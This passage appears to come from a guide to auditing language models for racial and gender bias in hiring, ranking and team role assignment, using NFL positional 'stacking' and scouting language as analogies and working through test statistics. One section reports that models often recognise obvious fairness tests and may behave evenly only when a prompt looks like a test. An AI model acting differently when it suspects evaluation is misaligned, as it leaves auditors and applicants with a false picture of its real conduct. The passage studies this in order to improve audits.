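The estimates rise with the sizes of the planted disparities, so the analysis works. But the first two intervals include zero, so an auditor who didn't know about those disparities would have reported no clear bias. Lukk found effects about that small in the charity rankings.

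An auditor can also calculate the detection limit, the smallest real effect that the test would probably find. If "probably" means 80% of the time, it is

detection limit ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error.

The standard error is the typical size of the estimate's random error. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% cutoff for significance, and the 0.84 adds enough margin for an effect at the detection limit to pass the cutoff four times out of five. For hiring rankings, the standard error was 0.090 of a place, so the detection limit was about 0.25. Lukk's largest ranking effect was 0.067, which this test would very likely have missed.

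Vohra and Ravikiran therefore added 600 ranking lists to the original 150 for hiring, which lowered the limit to 0.074. They then ran an equivalence test to check whether the effect was smaller than a size fixed beforehand, here 0.067. The test ruled out a difference of more than 0.052 of a place between Black and white names. They disclose that they decided to collect the extra data after seeing the first result, which makes this evidence a little weaker than a test planned from the start. For lending and triage the limits stayed at 0.132 and 0.232, so the study would probably have missed a penalty as large as Lukk's in either.

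The same reasoning shows how many pairs a yes-or-no audit needs. If *d* is the share of pairs with two different answers and *g* is the smallest gap the auditor wants to find, then

number of pairs ≈ 2.8² × *d* ÷ *g*².

If the answers differ in 6% of pairs, which is close to the figure for GPT-3.5-turbo, an audit needs about 1,200 pairs to detect a gap of 2 percentage points and about 19,000 to detect a gap of half a point. A company that tests 200 pairs and reports "no significant bias" has learned very little, and stating the smallest gap its test could detect would make that obvious.

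### Ties and obvious tests

In the simplest ranking test, a model ranks four applications that are identical except for the name. The models Vohra and Ravikiran tested gave all four the same rank every time. This perfect result is less informative than it looks, because the instructions allowed equal ranks for equally deserving applications, and these were word-for-word identical. The models also tied all four whenever the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood, but never when they differed in substance.

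A tie between identical records therefore shows only that the model can detect that they are identical. Employers rarely have to choose between identical applicants. Bias could still affect the choice between two people whose records are different but roughly equal, where either choice would be easy to defend.

Lukk found something similar with money. When the appeals differed only in the names, the typical model split the $10,000 equally every time. When the stories differed too, the typical model split it equally in only 2% of the lists that varied race, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121, about 5% of an equal four-way share. Part of the increase may be noise, because Lukk averaged the sizes of the gaps and ignored their direction, so chance differences between models could not cancel out.

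Lukk argues that equal splitting is specific to race and gender, because models seldom split equally when the appeals differed in the cause of the person's need. But many people would consider the cause relevant to who should get help. A hobby is a better comparison because it is irrelevant in the same way as race, and the hobby lists always produced ties.

Models can also often tell that they are being tested. In a new session, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had received earlier and asked what the request had been for. When given a list of possible answers, the models identified all of the obvious name tests as tests of fairness. They also chose that answer for 70% of the disguised tests, in which the applications differed as well as the names, and for 74% of similar lists of applications that contained no racial comparison. The models seem to have picked "a test of fairness"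 largely because it was on the list of answers. When asked to answer in their own words, they described 89% of the obvious tests as checks for bias, but only 2% of the disguised ones.

This matters because developers train models to avoid obvious discrimination. A model may have learned to treat names evenly when a prompt looks like a bias test, but not in ordinary use. The study can't show whether that happened, because the models described the hobby lists as bias tests just as often and tied every list of identical applications. That left no variation to separate the effect of recognizing a test from the effect of noticing that the text was the same. Until someone separates them, an even result on an obvious test is weak evidence about how a system treats real applicants, and even weaker evidence about biases inside a model that its answers don't show.

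### Designing a ranking audit

A disguised test needs applications of different quality, but then a group could look worse because its names happened to be on weaker applications. Vohra and Ravikiran avoided this with a balanced design called a Graeco-Latin square. The example below uses four applications, numbered 1 to 4, and four groups of names.

| | First in the list | Second | Third | Fourth |
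|---|---|---|---|---|
| List A | 1, Asian | 2, Black | 3, Hispanic | 4, white |
| List B | 2, Hispanic | 1, white | 4, Asian | 3, Black |
| List C | 3, white | 4, Hispanic | 1, Black | 2, Asian |
| List D | 4, Black | 3, Asian | 2, white | 1, Hispanic |

Across the four lists, every group appears once with each application and once in each place on the list. No single list looks like a bias test, but the auditor can compare the groups' average ranks directly.

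Balancing list positions matters because the order of a list affects how models rank. In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised rankings, being listed first improved rank by 0.11 of a place. That is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect in the same rankings. The difference between these two figures is uncertain, so the safe conclusion is that order mattered about as much as any demographic signal.

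The direction of the order effect isn't predictable either. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) asked four other models to compare résumés with known differences in qualifications. All four picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. Two of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, picked it less than half the time when it came first, so the order outweighed the qualifications. In lists of four, the strongest résumé did best when it was listed last.

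An order effect can produce a group difference even if the system doesn't react to names. If an employer's software lists applicants alphabetically or by the date they applied, and groups differ in their surnames or in how early they hear about openings, one group will more often get the favored place. Auditors should rotate the order in their own tests, but also run the system with the order the employer uses.

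A mistake Vohra and Ravikiran found in their own work shows how easily the balance can fail. When they reworded the instructions, Black-coded names appeared to get ratings 0.32 points lower than before. The schedule for this smaller test had put Black-coded names on weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those with white-coded names. Comparing the same applications reduced the effect to 0.01. An auditor who analyzes only part of the data should check that each group still has the same mix of applications.

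What an audit can find depends on whether the model gives a score or a yes-or-no answer. In one of Roy and colleagues' examples, removing three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé lowered MiniMax-M3's average score from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100, but the model still shortlisted every version. If losing three required skills doesn't change a yes-or-no answer, a modest bias against a name probably won't either. A score would show that bias, which would matter once the employer used scores to choose among shortlisted applicants.

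Ratings, decisions and rankings are therefore all worth testing and reporting. The tests should include the format and settings the employer uses. When Vohra and Ravikiran turned on step-by-step reasoning in a small follow-up with two models, the advantage for Black-coded names in hiring ratings fell from 0.075 points to 0.009.

Some ranking software scores how closely a résumé's text matches a job description. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) adapts the paired test to this software by measuring how many places a candidate moves and whether the move takes them on or off the shortlist. The demonstration covered signals such as sex, age and disability, but not race. The shortlist results were acceptable, but measures of the full ranking gave some borderline warnings, including one for the unaltered résumés. Running the same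 measures on unaltered résumés helps auditors avoid blaming a name for an ordinary weakness of the software.

### What a null result leaves open

The name tests of language models described above used researchers' own instructions, not products that employers were using. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports in full the Pymetrics study, the most extensive recent evidence on a deployed tool. Pymetrics scores how applicants play games, so there is no name to change. Across all applications, it recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. But among the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6% had a ratio below 0.8 that was still statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

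Only about 40% of applicants reported their race, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, a system that never receives a name can produce unequal results. Averaging can also hide opposite gaps in a name test, as it did with the quarterbacks and running backs Yost and Pitts studied. Gao and colleagues averaged their results over thousands of different jobs, so even an average gap of zero could hide opposite gaps for, say, analysts and assistants.

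Names are also a weak signal of race, and a model may react more strongly to other signals. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that when applications stated the candidate's race, some models favored non-white candidates if the job advertisement used inclusive wording and disadvantaged them if it used wording about cultural fit. An audit that uses one neutral advertisement would miss both effects.

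A more basic limit of the name test is that it leaves the rest of the record unchanged. In the earlier example of project leads, swapping names between the two groups would change nothing, because the software treats equal experience equally. The test would find no bias even though group A received 24 lead roles and group B received 52. Because it keeps experience exactly the same, it hides earlier steering, as a regression that controls for experience does.

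Getting through a screening stage also says little about what someone is offered afterward. Lukk describes a 2024 study by Nghiem and colleagues in which two models preferred candidates with female names when choosing whom to hire, but gave women lower salaries than equally qualified men when setting pay. Roles could show the same split. Suppose a warehouse's software reads 1,000 records under two names each and accepts all 2,000 applications. A test of hiring would find no discordant pairs. But if the software also recommends a role, there may be 60 pairs in which only the white-coded name gets supervisor training and 20 in which only the Black-coded name does. McNemar's test then gives

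(|60 − 20| − 1)² ÷ (60 + 20) ≈ 19.0,

far above the 3.84 cutoff. The auditor can use the same records, names and formula as before, and only has to record the role as well as the decision to hire. This version still judges each person alone, though, and would not show what happens when a system has to divide a limited number of roles among several people at once.

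## Testing AI systems that divide work within a team

A model that judges applications one at a time can be fair by giving the same answer to equal records. The models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested did this even when ranking applications, tying those that were identical except for the name. But software that has to pick one team lead can't give equal candidates the same result, just as a football coach can't start two quarterbacks. Dividing a limited set of roles among several people is therefore the closest AI counterpart to stacking.

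### Forced choices

The simplest test has a model assign two people to two roles. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models this way, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. In one test, the model wrote short profiles of a white and a Black job candidate, then recommended one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. GPT-4, which had shown little or no bias on standard bias tests, tended to recommend the white candidate as the executive. In another test, it tended to have Ben lead a workshop on management and his wife Julia lead one on weddings.

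The models wrote the profiles themselves, so GPT-4 may have described the white candidate as better suited to an executive job and then picked that candidate for it. The stereotype would still come from the model, but a company's software works from records written by people. The test therefore doesn't show how GPT-4 would treat two equally good records.

Forcing a model to choose between people seems to increase bias. In an earlier version of the paper, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), Bai and colleagues also asked GPT-4 yes-or-no questions about one person at a time. The bias was smaller but still present. For example, GPT-4 agreed 91% of the time that a female student should study science and 100% of the time that she should study humanities. Approving one person for a good role doesn't exclude anyone else, so a model can approve almost everyone.

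A model forced to choose between a man and a woman can also choose each about equally often overall while still sorting them into different occupations. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) gave six open models 332,044 job advertisements from an Indian government website. For each job, the model had to choose between an equally qualified "Mr. X" and "Ms. X" for an interview. The models chose the woman for between 1.4% (Ministral) and 87.3% (Gemma) of jobs.

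Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi then adjusted each model's cutoff so that it chose women for exactly half of the jobs. The index of dissimilarity across occupations still ranged from 0.21 to 0.38 for the six models, even though an audit of the overall rate would have found equality in all of them.

### Early tests with software teams

Research on whole teams has mostly used software development, where one project involves many different tasks. Treude and Hata (2023), in *She Elicits Requirements and He Tests*, began with the tasks alone. They wrote 56 sentences such as "As a software engineer, she tests" and used the translation program DeepL to translate them into Finnish and back into English. Finnish has one word for "he" and "she", so DeepL had to supply a gendered pronoun when translating back into English.

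DeepL returned "she tests" as "he tests" in all 100 rounds. For eliciting requirements, which means finding out what the software has to do, it returned "he" only 6% of the time. The other 94% came back as "he/she" or "he or she", so the low figure doesn't show that DeepL linked this task with women. Only four of the 5,600 translations kept the original "she".

For *Nigerian Software Engineer or American Data Scientist?*, Nakano, Shimari and colleagues (2024) collected 3,657 profiles from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They gave GPT-4 the usernames, locations and short biographies of eight people at a time, two from each of four countries, and asked it to choose six and assign each a role.

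The table shows the results of 100 such choices. The selection rates follow from how often GPT-4 picked both, one or neither of a country's two candidates.

| | United States | India | Nigeria | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates selected | 64.5% | 74.5% | 80.5% | 81% |
| Share of data scientists | 42% | 38% | 8% | 12% |
| Share of front-end developers | 13% | 18% | 45% | 24% |
| Share of junior developers | 6% | 18% | 0% | 76% |

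Americans were the least likely to get onto a team but held the most data scientist roles. Nigerians were selected often but rarely became data scientists. This looks a lot like stacking, but the percentages for data scientists could come from as few as 24 people, and those for junior developers from as few as 17.

The people also differed in more than their location. The model may have assigned an American the role of data scientist because the biography mentioned statistics. In their test of selection, Nakano and colleagues dealt with this problem by swapping locations between profiles. GPT-4 originally picked both Nigerian candidates 63% of the time, and this rose to 74% when their profiles gave an American location. The rate for the American candidates fell from 37% to 31% when their profiles gave a Nigerian location.

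So an American location improved the chance of selection, even though Americans had the lowest selection rate. Something else in their profiles must have counted against them, and anyone looking only at the original rates would have got the direction of the location bias wrong. Nakano and colleagues reported these exchanges only for selection, so it is unclear how much of the difference in roles came from location.

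### Three models and 3,000 teams

Parziale, Voria and colleagues (2026), in *Once Upon a Team*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale and added pronouns. They drew 1,000 GitHub profiles and divided them into 100 groups of ten, with two people from each of the United States, Brazil, India, the United Kingdom and Nigeria. GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek Chat and Claude 3.5 Haiku each picked six people from every group and gave each person one of Treude and Hata's 56 tasks. Each model did this ten times per group, for 1,000 team decisions per model and 3,000 in total.

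Parziale and colleagues used logistic regression to calculate odds ratios for selection. They controlled for features of the biography, such as its length and any mention of programming languages or years of experience. In the table, people who use he/him are the baseline for the pronoun rows, and Americans are the baseline for the country rows.

| Odds ratio for selection | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek Chat | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
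|---|---|---|---|
| They/them | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| She/her | 0.79 | 1.10 (not significant) | 1.05 (not significant) |
| Nigeria | 1.46 | 1.54 | 1.39 |
| Brazil | 1.02 (not significant) | 1.54 | 1.43 |
| India | 1.06 (not significant) | 1.52 | 1.05 (not significant) |

The penalty for they/them is very large. Six of every ten candidates made the team, so a typical candidate's odds were 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. An odds ratio of 0.03 would reduce those odds to 0.045, lowering the probability of making the team from 60% to about 4%.

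The other results don't match the paper's summary of them. Parziale and colleagues write in their introduction that Nigerian candidates were less likely to be selected, but these candidates had higher odds of selection than Americans in all three models. The paper also describes British candidates as favored, although every model was less likely to pick them than Nigerians. Women had lower odds of selection only in GPT-4o-mini.

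The task results come from a separate regression on the people whom the models selected. It compares each type of task with coding, the most common type. For organizational tasks, the figure for women is

(organizational ÷ coding, for she/her) ÷ (organizational ÷ coding, for he/him),

where each word stands for the share of people who got that kind of task.

| She/her compared with he/him | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek Chat | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
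|---|---|---|---|
| Organizational | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Requirements | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Clerical | 0.65 (not significant) | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Supportive | 0.14 (not significant) | 0.16 | 0.47 (not significant) |

These ratios are easy to misread because a lower ratio can mean less organizational work or more coding. Suppose 20% of the he/him group got organizational tasks and 40% got coding, a ratio of 0.5. GPT-4o-mini's figure of 0.66 would then put the she/her group's ratio at 0.33. That could mean 13% of the she/her group got organizational tasks and 40% got coding, or that 20% got organizational tasks and 61% got coding.

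Nearly all the significant ratios for she/her are below 1, so the simplest reading is that the models gave these people coding more often. Parziale and colleagues instead conclude that people using she/her got more clerical, communicative and supportive tasks, but their table shows less clerical work relative to coding and no significant increase in supportive work. The requirements result also differs from what one might expect from Treude and Hata, since eliciting requirements was the task that DeepL least often gave to "he". The pronouns a program attaches to a task may not reliably predict whom a model would assign to it.

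The results for Nigerians look more like stacking, as when teams readily sign a player but seldom make him quarterback. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku selected Nigerians more readily than comparable Americans, but the ratio of organizational tasks to coding they assigned to Nigerians was less than half the ratio for Americans (0.45 and 0.46 times, respectively). DeepSeek Chat showed no significant difference.

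### How much of this holds up

Every developer appears ten times per model, with the same biography, country, pronouns and rivals. Parziale and colleagues nevertheless treated the observations as independent because each profile belonged to a different developer. If a model gave the same answers in all ten runs, its 10,000 recorded decisions would contain no more information than 1,000, and the standard errors should be √10 ≈ 3.2 times as large.

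In that worst case, GPT-4o-mini's confidence interval for Nigerian candidates would run from about 0.92 to 2.32. The intervals for Nigerians in the other two models would also include 1, as would GPT-4o-mini's interval for women. The they/them penalty would remain, with upper limits of about 0.17 for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.54 for DeepSeek Chat. The models' answers probably varied somewhat between runs, so the right intervals are between these and the published ones.

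Some estimates have no usable confidence interval. GPT-4o-mini's odds ratio for people who listed she/her/they/them is about 25 million, with an interval from zero to infinity. This usually happens when a group is very small and the model selected all of its members or none. Other large figures, such as DeepSeek Chat's odds ratio of 48 for they/them and one category of software tasks, may also depend on very few people.

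The controls are also crude. In all three models, profiles whose biographies mentioned more years of experience had slightly lower odds of selection. The models may have preferred beginners, or counting keywords may be a poor way to measure experience. Parziale and colleagues didn't swap pronouns or locations between profiles, so even the they/them result could partly reflect other differences in what people wrote.

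Although the study aimed to examine country and pronouns together, its tables give a separate effect for each and none for combinations, such as Nigerian women. Combinations matter because a model can look fairly even on gender or country alone and still be biased against particular combinations of the two. Forcada Rodríguez, Perez-de-Viñaspre and colleagues (2025) found this in *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses*, where they asked five small models 300,000 times to suggest jobs for a laid-off friend, varying the friend's pronouns and country.

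GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku are also small models from 2024, and newer research doesn't make clear what to expect from their successors. In *BiasLab* (2026), all ten models tested leaned toward female managers when responding to statements about men and women as leaders. But *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, a medical study from 2026, found stronger stereotypes in the word associations of GPT-4o and DeepSeek Chat than in those of a much smaller model. Neither study had a model divide work among people, so an auditor should test the model the company uses and look for bias in both directions.

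### A better team test

The design below is an illustration, not an established method. Suppose a company's software forms teams of six and names one lead for each.

The auditor writes a large set of profiles of similar quality and randomly draws six for each team, then randomly assigns names that readers associate with group A to three of them and names associated with group B to the rest. Because the auditor reassigns names for every team, profiles don't stay tied to one group the way the GitHub profiles did. Each group needs many names, since a preference for one name could otherwise look like a preference for the whole group. The auditor also shuffles the order of the candidates and of the roles, in case the software tends to give the first role to the first person.

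The instructions should limit how many people can hold each role, such as one lead per team, so that the software has to choose between people. Parziale and colleagues limited the places on a team but let the models give several people the same task, so assigning one person to code didn't stop a model from assigning others to code too.

Now suppose the software forms 1,000 teams and names a lead from group A in 560 of them. If names made no difference, each lead would have an even chance of coming from either group. The standard error of the lead share is

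√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.0158, or 1.58 percentage points.

The observed share of 56% is 6 percentage points above 50%, and 6 ÷ 1.58 ≈ 3.8 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap this large, in either direction, less than once in 5,000 audits. The gap also matters in practice, because 18.7% of the 3,000 people in group A became leads, compared with 14.7% of the 3,000 in group B. That is an impact ratio of 0.79, just below the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule requires.

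A permutation test that shuffles the six names within each team gives the same answer without the formula. About 95% of the shuffled lead shares should be between 46.9% and 53.1%. The method also works for several roles at once if the index of dissimilarity replaces the lead share.

A thousand results are less informative if they come from only 100 teams. Suppose the auditor draws the names once for each of 100 teams and runs every team ten times. The variance of the lead share is then larger by a factor of

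1 + (10 − 1) × ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same team. If the software always repeats itself, ρ is 1 and the standard error rises to 5 points, so 56% is only 1.2 standard errors from chance. If ρ is 0.5, it is about 1.6. Drawing new names before every run avoids this problem even if the auditor reuses the profiles.

The test should also include enough teams. By the rule of 2.8 standard errors, a test with 1,000 teams would probably detect a lead share of 54.4% or more, but one with 100 teams would probably miss anything below 64%. Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle, since Parziale and colleagues paid about $30 for their 3,000 team decisions.

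### Why one person's role affects everyone else's

Choosing one person as lead rules out the other five, so outcomes within a team aren't independent. A test that treats the 6,000 people in the example as independent would put the gap at 4.2 standard errors instead of 3.8. The error is larger for smaller teams. With 1,000 teams of two, one person from each group, the same 56% would appear to be 5.4 standard errors from chance, because the test would count each decision twice, once for the person chosen and once for the other. Counting teams instead of people avoids this error.

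Bias in assigning one role also changes who fills the others. Group A's 560 leads leave 2,440 of its members for the other jobs, compared with 2,560 from group B. Even if the software fills those jobs without regard to names, group B will hold 51.2% of them. An auditor who also reports that group B gets more of the testing and documentation may be counting the same bias twice.

A person's chance of becoming lead also depends on their teammates' names. In a simple model, each person with a group A name has a weight of 1.27, each person with a group B name has a weight of 1, and a person's chance is their weight divided by the team's total. These weights give the 56% in the example when the team is evenly split, but other mixes give different chances.

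| Group A names in a team of six | Chance for each person with a group A name | Chance for each person with a group B name |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 16.7% |
| 1 | 20.3% | 15.9% |
| 3 | 18.7% | 14.7% |
| 5 | 17.3% | 13.6% |
| 6 | 16.7% | – |

A person with a group B name can see their chance of getting the role fall from 16.7% to 13.6% with no change to their own application. If everyone on the team has a group A name, the advantage disappears, because there is nobody to take the role from. A paired test that changes one person's name and records only that person's result would miss the effect on the other five team members.

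Real software may not follow such a simple model. It might favor group A only when group A is the majority, or it might spread the good roles across groups. The auditor should therefore test several group mixes, especially those common in the company's own teams.

An auditor also can't tell from teams of equally good candidates whether the software would pass over someone better. *To Mask or to Mirror* (2025) describes an experiment in which groups of people and groups of AI agents work on a survival exercise and choose a leader, with signs of gender either visible or hidden. Because the exercise measures each member's performance, the researchers can see whether the group passed over its best member. An auditor could likewise include teams with one clearly stronger candidate and compare how often the software picks that person as lead with a group A name and with a group B name.

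Software that learns from its earlier assignments needs a longer test. If its first leads come from group A and do well, it may keep choosing from group A and gather no evidence that group B's would have done just as well. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* that models can form new biases through this kind of trial and error. The auditor should run the software through a long series of assignments, feed back equally good results for both groups and check whether each group's share of leads drifts from 50%.

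## Checking the words and internal signals behind a rating

A team test can show that software favors one group when it names leads, but it doesn't show why. Equal scores can also hide differences that matter later. Suppose a company's LLM reviews two customer service agents and gives both 8 out of 10. It describes one as energetic and dependable, and the other as a good judge of difficult cases. An audit of the scores would find no gap, but a manager who reads the reviews to choose a team lead will probably pick the second agent.

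The written reasons are worth auditing too, although they aren't a record of how the model reached its score. An LLM writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece can depend only on what came before. If the instructions ask for the score first, the explanation can't have influenced it.

### How scouts describe quarterbacks

Before the NFL draft, in which teams take turns choosing college players, scouts and journalists publish assessments of the candidates. Mercurio and Filak (2010) examined 4,745 descriptions of Black and white quarterbacks that a major sports publication printed before the draft over ten years. The descriptions of Black quarterbacks emphasized physical gifts and a lack of mental skill, while those of white quarterbacks portrayed them as less gifted physically but better prepared and less likely to make mental errors.

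Bigler and Jeffries (2008) reported a similar contrast in draft experts' ratings. Woodward's *Professional football scouts* (2004) found that publications grading college prospects also praised Black players for physical qualities and white players for mental ones. Andscape's *Implicit bias and the NFL draft* (2016) attributes this pattern more to unconscious attitudes than to deliberate discrimination.

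In *Does Ethnicity Decide Whether an Athlete is Intelligent or Athletic?*, Lund and Katballe-Kristensen (2022) counted individual descriptions in two online profiles of each of 66 quarterbacks drafted in the first three rounds between 2010 and 2022. They counted each description once per player, so a writer repeating "smart" could not distort the totals.

| Description | White quarterbacks (44) | Black quarterbacks (22) |
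|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 45% | 27% |
| Smart | 36% | 9% |
| Leader | 55% | 36% |
| Poor decision-making | 23% | 23% |
| Poor at reading the defense | 18% | 64% |
| Better than a good athlete | 16% | 73% |
| Runner | 16% | 77% |

Most rows fit the stereotype, but the one for poor decision-making shows no gap. Lund and Katballe-Kristensen would have found equal criticism of players' minds if they had used only that row, and a more than threefold difference if they had used only the next one. "Runner" is also doubtful evidence of stereotyping, because Black quarterbacks did run more often in the seasons that Berri and Simmons studied.

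A better test compares the words with a measurement of what they describe. The political scientists Boylan, McMahon and Monroe did this in *NFL draft profiles are full of racial stereotypes* (Good Authority, 2017). They analyzed 175 quarterback profiles from the league's website, 43 of minority players and 132 of white players. All the players had attended the combine, where the league measures and tests prospects. A quarterback's actual weight did not predict whether his profile mentioned weight, but his race did. For a 223-pound quarterback, the estimated chance that the profile used the word "weight" was 27% for a minority player and 6% for a white player.

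The three researchers also checked whether the words predicted when teams drafted a player, after controlling for his college performance and combine results. For minority quarterbacks, words like "issues" were associated with a predicted draft position about half a round later, and words about intelligence or leadership with one about a full round earlier. But the words may not have caused these differences. A scout might write "issues" because of an injury he knows about that the statistics leave out, and the teams may know about it too.

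### Why race and position are hard to separate

The comparison becomes much harder when the players have different positions. *Investigating Sports Commentator Bias within a Large Corpus of American Football Broadcasts* (Merullo, Yeh and colleagues, 2019) draws on YouTube's automatic captions for 1,455 games from 1960 to 2019. The researchers matched names in the captions to team rosters, which gave them 267,778 mentions of 4,668 players. Five paid workers classified each of 2,720 players as white or nonwhite from his photograph and name, and all five agreed in 93% of cases. The researchers classified the other 1,948 themselves.

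They then collected the words close to each mention and modelled how likely each word was to describe a given player:

log P(word | player) = baseline + race effect + position effect + constant.

The baseline is the log of the word's usual frequency, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. In principle, the position effect accounts for words associated with a player's position, so the race effect shows how commentators treat white and nonwhite players differently.

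The model picked up a lot of football vocabulary. "Big" was associated with running backs because commentators talk about a "big hole", a gap in the defense for the runner. "Strong" was associated with defensive backs, most of whom are nonwhite, because of the term "strong safety". Anyone counting adjectives would have mistaken this for repeated praise of these players' strength. The phrases most associated with white players included "free safety", another position.

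The racial skew in positions makes it hard to compare white and nonwhite players in the same position, whatever model is used. Only about 5% of running backs were white, for example. A model that adds the effects of race and position also assumes that race matters equally in every position, so it can't represent a commentator who calls white quarterbacks smart but describes white and Black receivers alike.

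Merullo and colleagues also made two simpler comparisons. At all four main offensive positions, commentators used the last name alone more often for white players than for nonwhite players. Among quarterbacks, they did so in 20.0% of mentions of white players and 7.5% of mentions of nonwhite players. Some of the gap may come from how the researchers matched names to players. They kept a last name on its own only if it identified a single player in the game, so they would have lost more mentions of players with common surnames.

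The second comparison used a fixed list of positive words. The most distinctive words included "calm" and "smart" for white players and "speed" and "athletic" for nonwhite players. Among quarterbacks alone, "smart" and "athletic" still followed this pattern, but the distinctive words for nonwhite players also included "brilliant" and "awareness". The captions contained too few of the listed words to repeat the comparison for other positions. Some matches were false. For example, "beast" can come from "Beast Mode", the nickname of the running back Marshawn Lynch.

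Scouting reports have the same problem. theScore's *How racism is embedded in baseball's culture* describes a database of football reports in which "accuracy" appeared more often for white prospects and "cornerback", a defensive position, more often for Black ones. Scouts help decide who plays where, so their beliefs may have influenced the positions that some readers thought fully explained the difference. The analysis in The Society Pages notes that word counts can't separate scouts' biases from the way earlier coaches shaped the players. Buffington, in *Skill in Black and White*, studied commentary from the 2001–2002 season and still found a weaker form of the contrast between Black brawn and white brains. He too concluded that such studies have to account for stacking.

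Even within one position, the result can depend on what the counts are divided by. Leaf (2024), in *Historical Racism and Professional Football*, compared commentary on two quarterbacks who both run often, Lamar Jackson, who is Black, and Josh Allen, who is white. In five randomly chosen games each, commentators made 22 comments about Jackson's mental qualities and 29 about Allen's, which fits the usual pattern. But Jackson threw or ran with the ball 160 times and Allen 221 times, so per 100 of these plays Jackson received about 14 such comments and Allen 13. Jackson also received more physical comments, 74 to Allen's 44, and the relative gap was wider per 100 plays, at about 46 to 20. Two players can't represent two racial groups, but an auditor also has to choose what to divide by whenever employees have different workloads.

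### Auditing what an LLM writes about people

A paired test avoids much of this trouble by making the records identical. This goes further than Merullo and colleagues' suggestion that future researchers compare quarterbacks with similar performances. The auditor collects the score and the written assessment for each copy of the record. If only assessments of real employees are available, the comparison should stay within one role and include a measure of performance, as the Good Authority analysis did.

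As with roles, the auditor should define the word categories before looking at the results. Lund and Katballe-Kristensen began with four categories and changed them as they read, eventually combining leadership and work ethic into a new personality category. They discussed the risk of finding what they expected, which discussion alone can't remove.

Using an existing word list reduces this risk. For example, *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) applied German lists of agentic words (about assertiveness and ambition) and communal words (about cooperation and warmth) to LLM-written résumés. It found no broad gender difference in either. However, a general list can miss the vocabulary of a particular job, such as the words used to criticize how a quarterback reads a defense. One solution is to build a list from one batch of assessments and test it unchanged on a new batch.

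The list also needs rules for words that can describe either a person or the work.

| Word | Describes the person | Describes the work |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | "A strong analyst" | "Set a strong password" |
| Lead | "Ready to lead a team" | "Followed up a sales lead" |
| Support | "Supports her colleagues" | "Works on the support desk" |
| Sharp | "Has a sharp mind" | "Handled a sharp rise in calls" |

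Someone who can't see the names should check a sample of the matches. This would also catch negations such as "not yet ready to lead".

Suppose the auditor submits 1,000 records under two names each. In 180 pairs, only the white-coded copy's assessment praises the person's judgment, and in 100 pairs only the Black-coded copy's does. McNemar's test, which the auditor can use for words as well as decisions, gives

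(|180 − 100| − 1)² ÷ (180 + 100) ≈ 22.3.

This is well above the 3.84 cutoff, so the difference in wording is unlikely to be luck. The next step is to test whether the words predict the score. Suppose that, when the two assessments of a record differ, the copy with praise for judgment scores 0.5 points higher on a ten-point scale. The difference in wording would then account for an average gap of

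(180 − 100) ÷ 1,000 × 0.5 = 0.04 points.

That is tiny, so a clear bias in the words may be almost unrelated to any bias in the scores. The biased wording could still matter if managers read the assessments when they choose a lead. The auditor can test this by showing different managers the same assessment with and without the praise.

The words may also predict the score without affecting it. If the model gives the score first, it may generate words to match, and if it writes the words first, something else may influence both. In the second case, the auditor can edit the words and have the model produce a new score. The auditor should also report the full gap in scores, because controlling for the words could hide some of the bias, as controlling for experience can.

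### The wording of the job advertisement

The text that a model reads can affect its ratings too. For *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) wrote two versions of 20 job advertisements. One emphasized equal opportunity, and the other used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit". Six small models acted as recruitment agents. The prompt stated a candidate's race, and the models rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend each job to that candidate.

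| Candidate's stated race | Inclusive wording | Cultural-fit wording | Change | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 | 0.32 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 | 0.74 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 | 0.65 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 | 0.76 |

The effect size is a rank-biserial correlation. It is the chance that a random score under the inclusive wording is higher than a random score under the cultural-fit wording, minus the chance that it is lower. A value of 0 means neither wording tends to get higher scores, and 1 means the inclusive wording always gets the higher score.

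On average, the cultural-fit wording lowered Black candidates' scores the most, nearly removing their advantage over white candidates, who had the lowest average under both wordings. But one model, Mistral, rated non-white candidates 1.27 points lower than white ones under the cultural-fit wording, a gap that does not show in the six-model average.

Kitahara and Yamaguchi also tested gender, using 40 other advertisements. Women's average score was 7.53 for advertisements with communal wording and 6.72 for those with agentic wording, an effect size of 0.31. Men's scores were 7.11 and 6.85, a difference that was not statistically significant. These results don't establish that wording affects women more, which would require comparing the two drops directly, because a difference can be significant for one group and not the other even if the true effects are equal.

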